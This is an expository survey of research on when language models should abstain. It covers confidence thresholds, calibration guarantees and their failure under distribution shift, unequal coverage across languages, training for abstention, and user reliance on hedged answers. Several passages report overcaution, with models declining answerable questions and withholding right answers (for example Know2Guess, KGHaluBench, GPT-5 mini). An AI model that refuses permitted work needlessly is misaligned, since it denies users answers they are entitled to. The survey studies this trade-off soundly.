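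Different scoring schemes can produce the same threshold for answering. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a right answer at a threshold of 85% earns 0.15 points and a wrong one loses 0.85, so an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − 0.85 on average. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* includes a scheme with no penalty for errors. A right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0.75, so a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%.

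If abstaining is worth *a* points, the threshold is (*a* + *k*) ÷ (1 + *k*). Suppose a system can search instead of answering from memory, and a search is worth 0.6 points on average. With a penalty of *k* = 1, the threshold for answering from memory rises from 50% to 80%.

The penalty for a wrong answer can also depend on which answer the system gives. Abdaljalil and colleagues treat wrongly supporting a scientific claim as worse than wrongly rejecting one. By the same logic, a system should need more confidence to say that two drugs are safe together than to say they are not.

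*Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are accurate. The chance of being wrong must also include the chance that the question has no answer. A model might be 95% confident in each of a set of outdated answers when only 40% of them are right. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, the system will give them all and lose 1.4 points per answer on average.

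### Thresholds with a guarantee

Because a model's confidence often doesn't match its accuracy, developers can instead set the threshold using questions with known answers, called a calibration set. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses the simplest method, taking the lowest threshold at which the accepted answers reach the target accuracy.

A threshold chosen this way may have met its target by luck. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, tested three commercial systems that sort requests to a voice assistant into 59 types. For each of 51 languages, they chose a threshold that gave a 5% error rate on half of the requests, then applied it to the other half. The error rate there averaged 5.1–5.2%, but about half of the individual thresholds missed the 5% target.

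Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, add a safety margin when choosing the confidence threshold. Their method runs the model on the calibration set and records each answer's confidence and whether it was right. For each candidate threshold, it computes an upper confidence bound, a value that the true error rate exceeds only with a small probability δ. It then picks the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping the bound within the target error rate. If no threshold passes, it reports that the target is unattainable.

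The simpler of their two bounds, for *n* accepted answers, is

Upper bound = wrong answers ÷ *n* + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2*n*)

The other, called the Clopper–Pearson bound, uses the exact probabilities of a given number of errors. Suppose a system accepts 400 calibration answers and 12 are wrong, an observed error rate of 3%. With δ at 5%, the simple bound is 9.1% and the exact one is 4.8%, so this threshold meets a 5% target only under the exact bound.

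The more thresholds a developer tries, the more likely one is to pass by chance, so Dong and Shinnou's theorem requires the developer to fix a list of thresholds in advance and divide δ by their number. In their experiments, they skip this division and cite a shortcut called fixed-sequence testing. That test normally stops at the first threshold that fails, but their published procedure checks every threshold and keeps the last one that passes. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover their reported results.

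They tested seven open models on TriviaQA, using semantic entropy as the signal, and repeated each experiment with 100 random splits of the data into calibration and test halves. The table gives results with the exact bound for three of the models. The shares of questions answered are averages over the splits in which a threshold passed.

| Model | Error rate without abstaining | Splits with no threshold for a 5% target | Share answered, 5% target | Share answered, 10% target |
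|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 0 | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 34 | 24% | 52% |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 99 | 30% | 57% |

At the 10% target, all seven models had average error rates below 10% on the test halves. At the 5% target, the simple bound never produced a threshold for six of the seven. An answer counted as right if a program rated it similar enough to the reference answer, so the guarantee covers only errors the program detects.

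The guarantee also covers all runs together, including those that find no threshold, so the thresholds that do pass can be less safe than the guarantee implies. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Vicuna-13B passed the 5% target in only 14 of 100 splits, and its error rate in those splits averaged 5.5%. When a method rarely finds a threshold, the ones it finds are more likely to have passed by luck.

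### Conformal abstention

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, get a different guarantee from conformal prediction, a family of methods that compare a new case with graded earlier ones. Their confidence signal is agreement between repeated answers, with the model itself judging which ones match. With *n* calibration questions, the system uses the lowest threshold for which

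(wrong answers given + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ target

The added 1 counts the new question as a wrong answer. With 999 calibration questions and a target of 5%, the system can give at most 49 wrong answers on the calibration set. The chance that it gives a wrong answer to the next question is then at most 5%, averaged over possible calibration sets.

This limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system doesn't answer. If the system answered only 200 of the 999 questions and got 49 of them wrong, it would meet the 5% target even though its selective risk was 24.5%. Dong and Shinnou's target is more useful for a person who acts on the answers.

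The conformal proof doesn't apply directly to selective risk, because it requires a quantity that never increases as the threshold rises. Selective risk can increase, as it did for the ten invented answers, even though the number of wrong answers cannot. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) therefore relies on an argument about large calibration sets. Linear Expectation Constraints is another method meant to control selective risk, but *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the method's rule for choosing a threshold can miss the target.

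### When the mix of questions changes

All these guarantees assume that future questions resemble the calibration set. Formally, the calibration questions and the new one must be exchangeable, which means every order is equally likely. A new kind of question, or a change in how common each kind is, breaks this assumption.

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, showed the problem with an early model that found answers in a given passage. They trained it on the SQuAD question set and tested it on a mixture of SQuAD and other sets. When its confidence was 60%, it was right on about 80% of SQuAD questions but only 45% of the others. A developer who calibrated on SQuAD alone might accept answers at that confidence, expecting about 80% to be right. If half of those answers were to questions from the other sets, only about 62% would be right.

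In the mixed test, the model could answer 48% of the questions at 80% accuracy when it used its own confidence to choose them. A small classifier, trained on SQuAD and one of the other sets, raised the share answered to 56% on sets it had not seen. Perfectly ranking the answers would have allowed 75%. The classifier used the length of the passage as well as the model's probabilities, which probably helped it tell one kind of question from another. The classifier made almost no difference when all the test questions came from a single source.

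A threshold can fail when the proportions of different kinds of question change, even if the kinds themselves stay the same. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for three small models on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions, with a 10% error target. They then tested the models on a mix in which half the questions were hard and a sixth were easy. The error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B, 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and 15% for Gemma-3-4B, compared with 9–11% of trials when the mix stayed the same.

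Salem and colleagues defined a hard question as one on which the model was unsure, so the test shifted the same signal that the threshold used. When they defined difficulty with a different model, the error rate still exceeded the target in 31–39% of trials.

Changing the prompt can have the same effect. After Salem and colleagues switched to a prompt that asked Qwen3-4B to reason, its selective risk under the old threshold rose from 7% to 20%. A new threshold brought it back to 7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%.

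As facts change, more of a model's stored answers become outdated, even if people keep asking the same questions. The calibration set can also go out of date. If its answer key still names a former head of state, the model's outdated answer counts as correct, and the threshold looks safer than it is. Developers would have to update the answer key and recalibrate, even if the model hasn't changed.

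### Errors that a higher threshold leaves in place

Confidence signals often fail to detect outdated answers, which limits how well a confidence threshold can screen them out. In an invented example, a system answers 730 of 1,000 questions and abstains on the other 270. The table groups its answers by kind of fact and scores them under three penalties for errors.

| Kind of fact | Answers | Right | Wrong | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 | Score, penalty 9 |
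|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, unchanged | 600 | 588 | 12 | 576 | 552 | 480 |
| Rare | 50 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 10 | −50 |
| Changed | 80 | 32 | 48 | −16 | −112 | −400 |
| All | 730 | 660 | 70 | 590 | 450 | 30 |

The selective risk is 70 ÷ 730, or 9.6%. Changed facts account for 11% of the answers and 48 of the 70 errors.

Suppose the system is less confident about the rare facts, but as confident about the facts that have changed as about the common ones. A threshold high enough to remove all 50 answers about rare facts leaves 60 errors in 680 answers, or 8.8%. A higher threshold might remove half of the remaining answers of each kind, leaving 30 errors in 340 answers, again 8.8%. A method that looked for a threshold with a 5% error rate would find none, even though 98% of the 600 answers about common facts were right.

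If the system instead recognises questions about changed facts and abstains on them, it makes 22 errors in 650 answers, or 3.4%, and coverage falls only from 73% to 65%. If it searches for the answers to those 80 questions and gets 90% of them right, it makes 30 errors in 730 answers, or 4.1%, and coverage stays at 73%.

The benefit depends on how well the system recognises these questions. If it catches 60 of the 80 and abstains on them, 12 of the other 20 answers will still be wrong, and the selective risk will be 5.1%. Wrongly flagging a few common facts does less harm if the system searches instead of abstaining, because it can still answer them.

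In the table, answers about rare facts are worth giving as a group when the penalty is 1 or 3, but not when it is 9. Answers about changed facts lose points under all three penalties. If twice as many people asked about changed facts, for instance after an election, the selective risk would rise to 14.6% with the same model and threshold.

### Guarantees for each kind of question

In group-conditional calibration, a developer sets a separate threshold for each group of questions, using calibration questions from that group. The idea is older than language models. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper on classifying satellite and aerial images, reports that Chow's rule, which uses a single threshold, is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and that several thresholds give a better trade-off between errors and rejections.

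In the experiment by Salem and colleagues with more hard questions, setting a separate threshold for each of the three difficulty levels cut the share of trials that missed the target from 47% to zero for one model and from 32% to zero for another. For Gemma-3-4B, the share fell only from 15% to 11%, because its confidence ranked answers poorly.

Each group needs its own calibration data. The table gives the smallest number of accepted calibration answers each group needs to certify one threshold with 95% confidence, assuming all of them are correct. The last column splits the 5% chance of failure among ten groups so that all ten guarantees hold together.

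| Error target | One group | Each of ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 51 |
| 5% | 59 | 104 |
| 1% | 299 | 528 |

With a single group and a 5% target, the developer needs 59 accepted answers if none are wrong, 93 if one is wrong, and 124 if two are wrong. If the system accepts a quarter of the questions in a group, the developer must grade four times as many questions.

Experiments confirm that small samples are not enough. Yao and colleagues tried to certify a 5% error rate for each language with 90% confidence. They succeeded in 2–30% of attempts with 150 graded requests per language, depending on the system, and in 18–87% with 500. When Salem and colleagues calibrated Llama-3.1-8B on a new set of questions with a 10% target, it could answer none of the questions after 25 graded examples, 28% after 50, 56% after 100 and 70% after 500.

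Salem and colleagues handle small groups by arranging groups in a hierarchy. Their system first applies the threshold for the narrowest group a question belongs to. If the question doesn't pass, or the group has too little data, the system moves to a broader group. The broader group's threshold comes from calibration questions that went unanswered at the narrower levels, and these tend to be harder.

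With this method, neither Qwen3-4B nor Llama-3.1-8B exceeded the 10% target in 500 trials on the science questions, but coverage fell to 48% for both, from 85% for Qwen and 70% for Llama. Gemma-3-4B answered only 8% of the questions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test, the models answered almost none of the questions.

The choice of groups matters more than the arrangement. Salem and colleagues grouped questions by the model's own uncertainty, which wouldn't separate outdated answers from right ones when the model is equally confident in both. A system must also be able to assign a question to its group before it knows the answer. It can recognise that a question is about an office-holder, but it can't tell whether the office has changed hands since the model was trained. A guarantee for all questions about office-holders would therefore cover both changed and unchanged facts, and it would fail if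 an election altered the proportions.

Multicalibration requires a system's confidence to match its accuracy within every group on a long list, even when the groups overlap. For example, one question could belong to the groups for questions about law, questions in Arabic and questions about office-holders. A typical procedure looks for a group and a confidence level at which accuracy doesn't match confidence, corrects the confidence there, and repeats until no large mismatch remains.

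If a system gave its answers about recent prices 95% confidence but only 40% of them were right, this procedure would lower the confidence to about 40%. Chow's rule would then reject those answers at a penalty of 1 or more. But the procedure can correct only the groups on its list, and it needs enough graded questions in each. It also doesn't identify which answers in a group are right.

### How abstention can widen gaps

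Selective prediction can raise average accuracy while leaving some groups further behind. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied this in five image and text datasets that contained misleading clues. In one dataset, a model judged whether one sentence followed from another, and words such as "not" could mislead it. When the model answered only half of the questions instead of all of them, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the second-worst, widening the gap between them from 12 to 20 points.

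When a model identified hair colour in photographs of celebrities, its accuracy on the worst-performing group fell as it abstained more. In that group, the answers it was most confident about were more likely to be wrong. Outdated answers could produce the same pattern if a model is most confident about the facts that appeared most often in old text.

Users can also get unequal service depending on their language. Yao and colleagues applied a 90% threshold to all 51 languages and looked at requests that a system classified correctly in both English and another language. The English version passed the threshold 8.6–11.7 percentage points more often. For OpenAI's system, coverage was 59% in English and 36% in Swahili. Few accepted answers were wrong in any language, so the main disadvantage for Swahili speakers was that the system withheld correct answers.

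Even when each language had its own threshold, fitted to a 5% error rate, coverage in English was still 17–19 points above the average of the other languages. A system can usually achieve both equal error rates and equal coverage across groups only if its signal works equally well for each group. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that groups get equal coverage at every threshold only if they have the same distribution of confidence.

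The gap can be much larger when the model is also less accurate. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, gave seven open models multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages. To match their error rate on the full set of English questions, the models could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions. Perfect ranking would have allowed 51%. The 7.6% is probably optimistic, because Grimbly chose the thresholds after seeing which answers were right.

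Recalibration cut the average calibration error in the African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05, but it did not change the order of the answers, so coverage stayed the same. A developer who checked only calibration would miss the lack of improvement in coverage.

Improving the answers can help more than adjusting the threshold. Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate across groups before any abstention, and found that abstaining then improved accuracy in every group. Yao and colleagues translated requests into English first, which reduced the gap with English at the 90% threshold to 0.8–1.4 points, but English still led by 7–14 points at a common 5% error rate.

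## Training models to say they do not know

Developers can train a model to say "I don't know" itself, rather than apply a threshold to an answer it has already produced. The system then needs no separate confidence signal in use. However, training also fixes how often the model abstains, so it would be equally cautious with a pub quiz player and a pharmacist.

### Fine-tuning on the model's own errors

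*R-Tuning* (2023) is an early method of this kind. Researchers ask the model a set of training questions, replace the answers it gets wrong with "I don't know", and train the model on the result. Tuned models with 3 to 13 billion parameters were much more accurate on the questions they answered than ordinary models were on all questions. That comparison favours any model that can skip hard questions, so it doesn't show how many right answers were lost through tuning.

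Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, measured the downside of R-Tuning, which they used as a baseline for their own method. They sampled 256 replies to each training question and relabelled the question only if none was right. A question that the model gets right once in 256 attempts keeps its original answer, so the model still learns to answer some questions it nearly always gets wrong.

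*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applies R-Tuning to models that use retrieval. It also tests a variant that adds retrieved text to the training prompts and trains the model to refuse questions it can't answer even with that text.

### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for wrong answers

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to each question, a program scores them, and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. TruthRL gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer, then compares each reply's score with the average score for that question.

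Suppose that two of eight replies are right, five are wrong and one is an abstention. The average score is −3/8, so the abstention scores above average and becomes more likely. If five are right and two are wrong, the average is 3/8 and the abstention becomes less likely. Abstention thus becomes more likely whenever wrong replies outnumber right ones, which matches the 50% threshold that Chow's rule gives for a one-point penalty. If abstentions scored −1, like wrong answers, they could never score above average. Wei and colleagues also tried this, and abstention almost disappeared.

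The table gives closed-book results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over four question sets.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 32% | 53% | 15% | 62% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers only | 25% | 75% | 0% | 75% |
| R-Tuning | 20% | 34% | 47% | 63% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstentions scored as errors | 37% | 63% | 0% | 63% |
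| TruthRL | 31% | 21% | 49% | 40% |

R-Tuning removed more than a third of the wrong answers, but it also removed so many right answers that the selective risk didn't improve. Part of this loss came from the fine-tuning itself, since training on correct answers alone made the model less accurate. TruthRL removed about three-fifths of the wrong answers and lost only one right answer per 100 questions. The loss was larger on Qwen2.5-7B, where right answers fell from 23% to 19% and wrong answers from 61% to 13%. When Llama could read retrieved documents, TruthRL raised its share of right answers from 38% to 44% and cut wrong answers from 54% to 19%.

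### Rewards for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to give an answer and a confidence, and reward both. Their reward uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome:

Reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the stated confidence. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the average reward works out as

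*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The second term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so a model scores highest on average by stating its confidence honestly. With a 40% chance of being right, it averages 0.16 if it states 40%, 0 if it states 0%, and −0.09 if it states 90%. The first term grows with *p*, so the model also scores highest by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

A scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities in this way is called proper, but not every proper rule would work here. The logarithmic score adds ln *q* for a right answer and ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would then earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn 0. Training could therefore teach the model to give answers it is sure are wrong. The Brier penalty avoids this because it never exceeds 1, the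 value of a right answer.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. Compared with a reward for correctness alone, the Brier reward cut the expected calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy was 62% instead of 63%. On six other question sets, AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.68, but the calibration error fell only from 0.46 to 0.21, so confidence was still badly off on unfamiliar questions. The trained model also still answers every question until someone adds a confidence threshold. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward.

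### Prompts that announce the penalty

Developers can also change a model's instructions without retraining it. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) ask the model for its confidence and tell it that it will score 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". They also give it five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. The table shows coverage and selective risk on PopQA.

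| Model | Plain question | Told it may say "I don't know" | I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97%, risk 53% | 29%, risk 22% | 56%, risk 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100%, risk 44% | 70%, risk 33% | 71%, risk 32% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96%, risk 68% | 0.2%, risk 12% | 45%, risk 52% |

Llama declined almost every question when it was simply allowed to abstain. I-CALM avoided that, but the models didn't follow the payoffs closely. Those payoffs make answering worthwhile only above a 70% chance of being right, so a model with accurate confidence would have got fewer than 30% of its answers wrong, but all of them got at least 30% wrong.

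In a version without the principles, Zong and colleagues raised the announced penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100. GPT-5 mini should then have answered only when almost certain, but it kept answering about 69% of the questions and getting about 42% of those wrong. When they raised the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 points, the share of its answers that were wrong fell to 29%. But it still answered about 43% of the questions, although the best strategy with that reward is to abstain every time. The model seems to treat the announced payoffs more as a hint to be cautious than as numbers to calculate with.

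Another option that doesn't require retraining is to amplify the components inside the model that promote abstention. Nguyen and colleagues did this, but it also made their models decline more answerable questions.

### AbstentionBench and reasoning models

Some questions have no right answer, however much the model has learned. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 question sets, with more than 35,000 questions, and sorts the unanswerable ones into six kinds. The dog example in the table is from that paper, and the others are invented.

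| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | How many people will live on Mars in 2150? |
| False premise | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? |
| Stale | Who leads a country that has changed leader since the model's cutoff? |
| Subjective | Is it wrong to eat meat? |
| Underspecified context | How much of a drug should a dog get, given a dose per kilogram but no weight? |
| Underspecified intent | When did the war end? |

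The benchmark counts a reply as an abstention if the model being tested says it doesn't know, adds caveats, or points out what makes the question unanswerable. A small language model graded the replies, and its grades matched human labels on about 88% of a sample.

The 20 models, from 2024 and early 2025, abstained reliably only on questions whose answers are unknown. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped the models do so when they should, and it caused few needless abstentions.

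Ravikumar cites the 24% drop in abstention after reasoning training as evidence that rewards encourage guessing. The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, the subjects this training emphasises. Models often invented the missing information. Giving them more tokens to reason with raised accuracy but left abstention unchanged or made it worse, although results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

Tülu 3, an open model, provides better evidence about rewards because its developers released a version from each stage of training. Each version continues from the one before, so differences between model families can't explain changes in abstention. Abstention mostly improved when the developers trained the model on example replies and then on people's preferences, but it got worse when they rewarded the model for verifiably correct answers.

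The reasoning often contained doubts that did not appear in the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

### Changing a model with one example

A model that already detects when it can't answer a question may need very little training to say so. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) used a single training question, about the price of a 36-minute payphone call. The call costs 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the question doesn't give the rate for the first sixteen.

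The model wrote 32 replies to this question without special instructions. A frozen copy of the model then processed the same replies, with an added instruction to answer if the question was answerable and abstain if it was not. Training moved the first model's token probabilities towards the copy's. The researchers repeated this ten times, so the "one example" involved 320 replies.

On a test of 744 questions in mathematics, history and science, Qwen3-4B correctly declined to answer 86% of the unanswerable questions after training, up from 47%. The instruction alone raised the rate to 75%. The share of answerable questions it got right fell from 91% to 87%, and the share it wrongly declined rose from zero to 3%. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, did slightly worse after training than with the instruction alone.

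The choice of example mattered. Training on the same payphone question with the missing rate filled in did not help, and neither did training on two intricate puzzles on which even the instructed copy hardly changed its behaviour.

Before training, Qwen3-4B's reasoning identified the missing information on nearly four-fifths of the unanswerable questions, but the model still answered 43% of those. After training, it answered 4.5%. A probe of its internal states distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions equally well before and after training, with an AUROC of about 0.96. The training therefore changed how the model responded to missing information that it could already detect.

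Li and Gu expect the method not to help with errors where even the instructed model shows no sign of uncertainty, which limits its use for factual questions. For example, a model that confidently names a former head of state as the current one would probably keep doing so.

### Trained abstention against a separate selector

An October 2026 study, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compares training a model to abstain with training a separate selector to judge its answers. Both start as copies of Qwen3-14B. The researchers trained the selector on 8,000 answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions, with each answer labelled right or wrong. The selector estimates the chance that an answer is right, and the system shows the answer only if the estimate exceeds a requested threshold.

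The researchers also trained the answering model with four variants of reinforcement learning, whose penalties either depended on the threshold or stayed fixed. The table shows coverage averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%.

| Method | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA risk | NQ-Open coverage | NQ-Open risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79% | 43% | 57% | 74% |
| Reinforcement learning, four variants | 28–46% | 22–31% | 10–23% | 49–59% |
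| Original model's P(True), calibrated | 20% | 23% | 11% | 64% |
| Trained selector | 31% | 15% | 10% | 43% |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the calibrated signal and got fewer of its answers wrong. Most of the extra coverage came at the 85% threshold, where the calibrated signal let through only two of 2,000 answers.

The results for reinforcement learning varied too much between runs to show which variant was best. Each run also used only 504 questions, so the results are weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general. According to the study, this training can teach a model to abstain more only if the model already abstains sometimes. If all the sampled replies to a question are answers, a higher penalty lowers all their scores equally and doesn't change how they compare.

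The selector's estimates no longer matched its accuracy on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google. The selector still ranked answers better than the original signal did, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.65. But at the 85% threshold, 34% of its answers were wrong, when fewer than 15% should have been. Always abstaining would have been better under the study's scoring rule.

Some of that failure may come from the grading. The program accepted an answer only if it matched a listed one. A person reviewed 62 answers that it had marked wrong and judged 40 of them right. The sample wasn't representative, so the true error rates are unknown. Correcting just those cases brought the selector's NQ-Open score close to that of always abstaining.

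*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches at equal coverage on three models and three question sets. At a given coverage, a method can lower the risk by answering more accurately or by choosing better which questions to decline. Of the questions that TruthRL's models declined, the original model had answered 84% incorrectly. Semantic entropy, applied to the original model, did equally well at 85%. TruthRL still had a lower risk, 27% against 31%, because its training had also made the answers more accurate.

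The researchers therefore trained models for accuracy alone and used a probe to decide which answers to withhold. This lowered the risk by 1.5 points more than TruthRL did, averaged over three versions of TruthRL. All of that advantage came from the reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. On the other two models, TruthRL did better by 0.3 points. R-Tuning did worse than no training, with a risk of 29%, compared with 24% for the original model using semantic entropy.

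A separate selector is also easier to adjust. Retraining TruthRL with abstention rewards from −0.5 to 0.5 changed coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine cases, whereas moving a selector's threshold can produce any coverage. This gives a developer who has to serve both the quiz player and the pharmacist a strong reason to train the model for accuracy and leave abstention to a separate component.

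### Right answers withheld

Every method of abstention withholds some answers that would have been right. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on 867 answerable questions and 213 with no known answer, most of the latter about invented people, prizes and records. Qwen3-8B declined all of the unanswerable questions, but also 36% of the answerable ones. Qwen3.5-9B declined 92% of the unanswerable questions and only 6% of the answerable ones, but a test with only unanswerable questions would have ranked Qwen3-8B first.

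Meng and colleagues call the 36% unnecessary, but a question can have an answer that the model doesn't know. Qwen3-8B was right on just over half of the questions it attempted, so it would probably have got many of the declined ones wrong.

Zong and colleagues measured more directly how many correct answers models withhold when they abstain, by making them guess after each abstention. When allowed to say "I don't know", GPT-5 mini withheld 53% of the answers it would have got right. With I-CALM, it withheld 19%.

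*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 models to describe random subjects from Wikidata and include three specified details. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini declined 0.4% of the questions, and its successor GPT-5 mini declined 50%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 2%. Developers' choices about when a model should decline evidently differed widely by 2025, even between two generations of one product.

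The benchmark first checks whether a reply broadly matches the subject's Wikipedia description. Out of 100 questions, GPT-4.1 mini gave about 78 replies that matched and 22 that didn't, while GPT-5 mini gave about 46 that matched and 4 that didn't. If the two models know about the same amount, GPT-5 mini avoided about 18 bad descriptions but also withheld about 32 good ones. That is a poor trade if a bad description does as much harm as a good one does good, but a reasonable one if a bad description does three times that much harm. The automatic check agreed with people only 79% of the time, so these numbers are rough.

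### Gaps in knowledge or the look of a question

A model could learn to abstain on questions that look obscure instead of those it can't answer. In Know2Guess, a simple classifier that saw only the words and letter patterns of a question separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Words such as "observatory" and "festival" helped it identify the invented questions. Qwen3-8B's perfect score could therefore reflect the style of the questions.

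The strongest evidence that models detect a real gap comes from questions with missing information. Many of the mathematics questions in Li and Gu's test come in nearly identical pairs, one of which lacks a necessary fact. After training, Qwen3-4B handled 91% of the questions in that part correctly, which it could hardly have done from wording alone.

The evidence is weaker for missing knowledge. TruthRL's models answered 20–43% of questions on PopQA, which has many rare facts, and 73–90% on TriviaQA. That difference is in the right direction, but a model that had only learned to decline questions about obscure names would show the same pattern. A better test would use questions that look alike. For example, a model that has learned when one small-town bridge opened but not another should decline only the question about the second.

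### Outdated and contested answers

Training on a model's own errors depends on the answer key. If the key is out of date, training reinforces the outdated answer. A newer key would mark the answer wrong, but the model may have little besides the type of question to associate with the error. It might then learn to decline all questions about office-holders, including the many it could answer. The probe that Elbadry and colleagues trained to recognise facts that have changed suggests that small models contain a more specific signal, which abstention training might be able to use.

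AbstentionBench suggests that general improvement won't solve the problem. When asked about facts that had changed since their training cutoffs, more accurate models tended to abstain less often when they should have. One likely reason is that a model with more stored facts has more outdated answers to give.

Contested questions need a different reward, because accepting only one answer teaches a model to pick a side, and rewarding "I don't know" teaches it to withhold a disagreement it could have described. AbstentionBench would accept a reply that sets out the competing views, but it doesn't check whether the reply represents them fairly. Training a model to represent them fairly would need a grader that has read the sources.

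## Telling users that an answer is doubtful

A system that detects a risky question can give an answer with a warning instead of abstaining. The warning helps only if users check the answers that are wrong. Researchers call this goal appropriate reliance, which means accepting right answers and doubting wrong ones. A user who trusts every answer less will also reject more right answers.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured this in cases where a person's own first answer differed from the AI's:

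Appropriate reliance ratio = share of right answers accepted ÷ share of wrong answers accepted

Suppose users accept 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, a ratio of 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that they accept both equally often. A warning that lowers these shares to 75% and 50% makes users more suspicious but leaves the ratio at 1.5. If the system is right 90% of the time, that warning makes users reject about 14 more right answers and only one more wrong answer in every 100. A warning that lowered the shares to 85% and 34% would raise the ratio to 2.5.

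### The confidence that readers infer

Chatbots seldom display a confidence signal, so readers have to judge an answer by its text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well readers do this. Each of 301 people read a model's answers to 40 multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

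Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations overestimated the models' accuracy. The readers' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59–0.60, compared with 0.75–0.78 for the models' own confidence signals. The confidence signals therefore contained useful information about errors that the explanations did not convey.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how confident their wording was. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only an answer and a statement of confidence. Adding background to a doubtful answer may therefore just make it more convincing.

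Readers responded to the words "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure". To simulate a system that chooses these words by its confidence signal, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the signal. Readers' estimates of how likely an answer was to be right were then better calibrated, and they better separated right answers from wrong ones.

However, their answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, because they had little knowledge of their own. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when people overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

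### Hedging in words

A warning can have more effect when users can check other sources. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Three groups saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong, and a fourth group saw no AI answers. For two of the three groups with AI answers, half of the answers began with a hedge. One group saw hedges in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…"), and the other saw impersonal ones ("It's not clear, but it seems like…").

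| Group | Same answer as the AI | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% | 89% | 33% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% | 90% | 48% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% | 89% | 40% |
| No AI | 58% | 74% | 78% | 65% |

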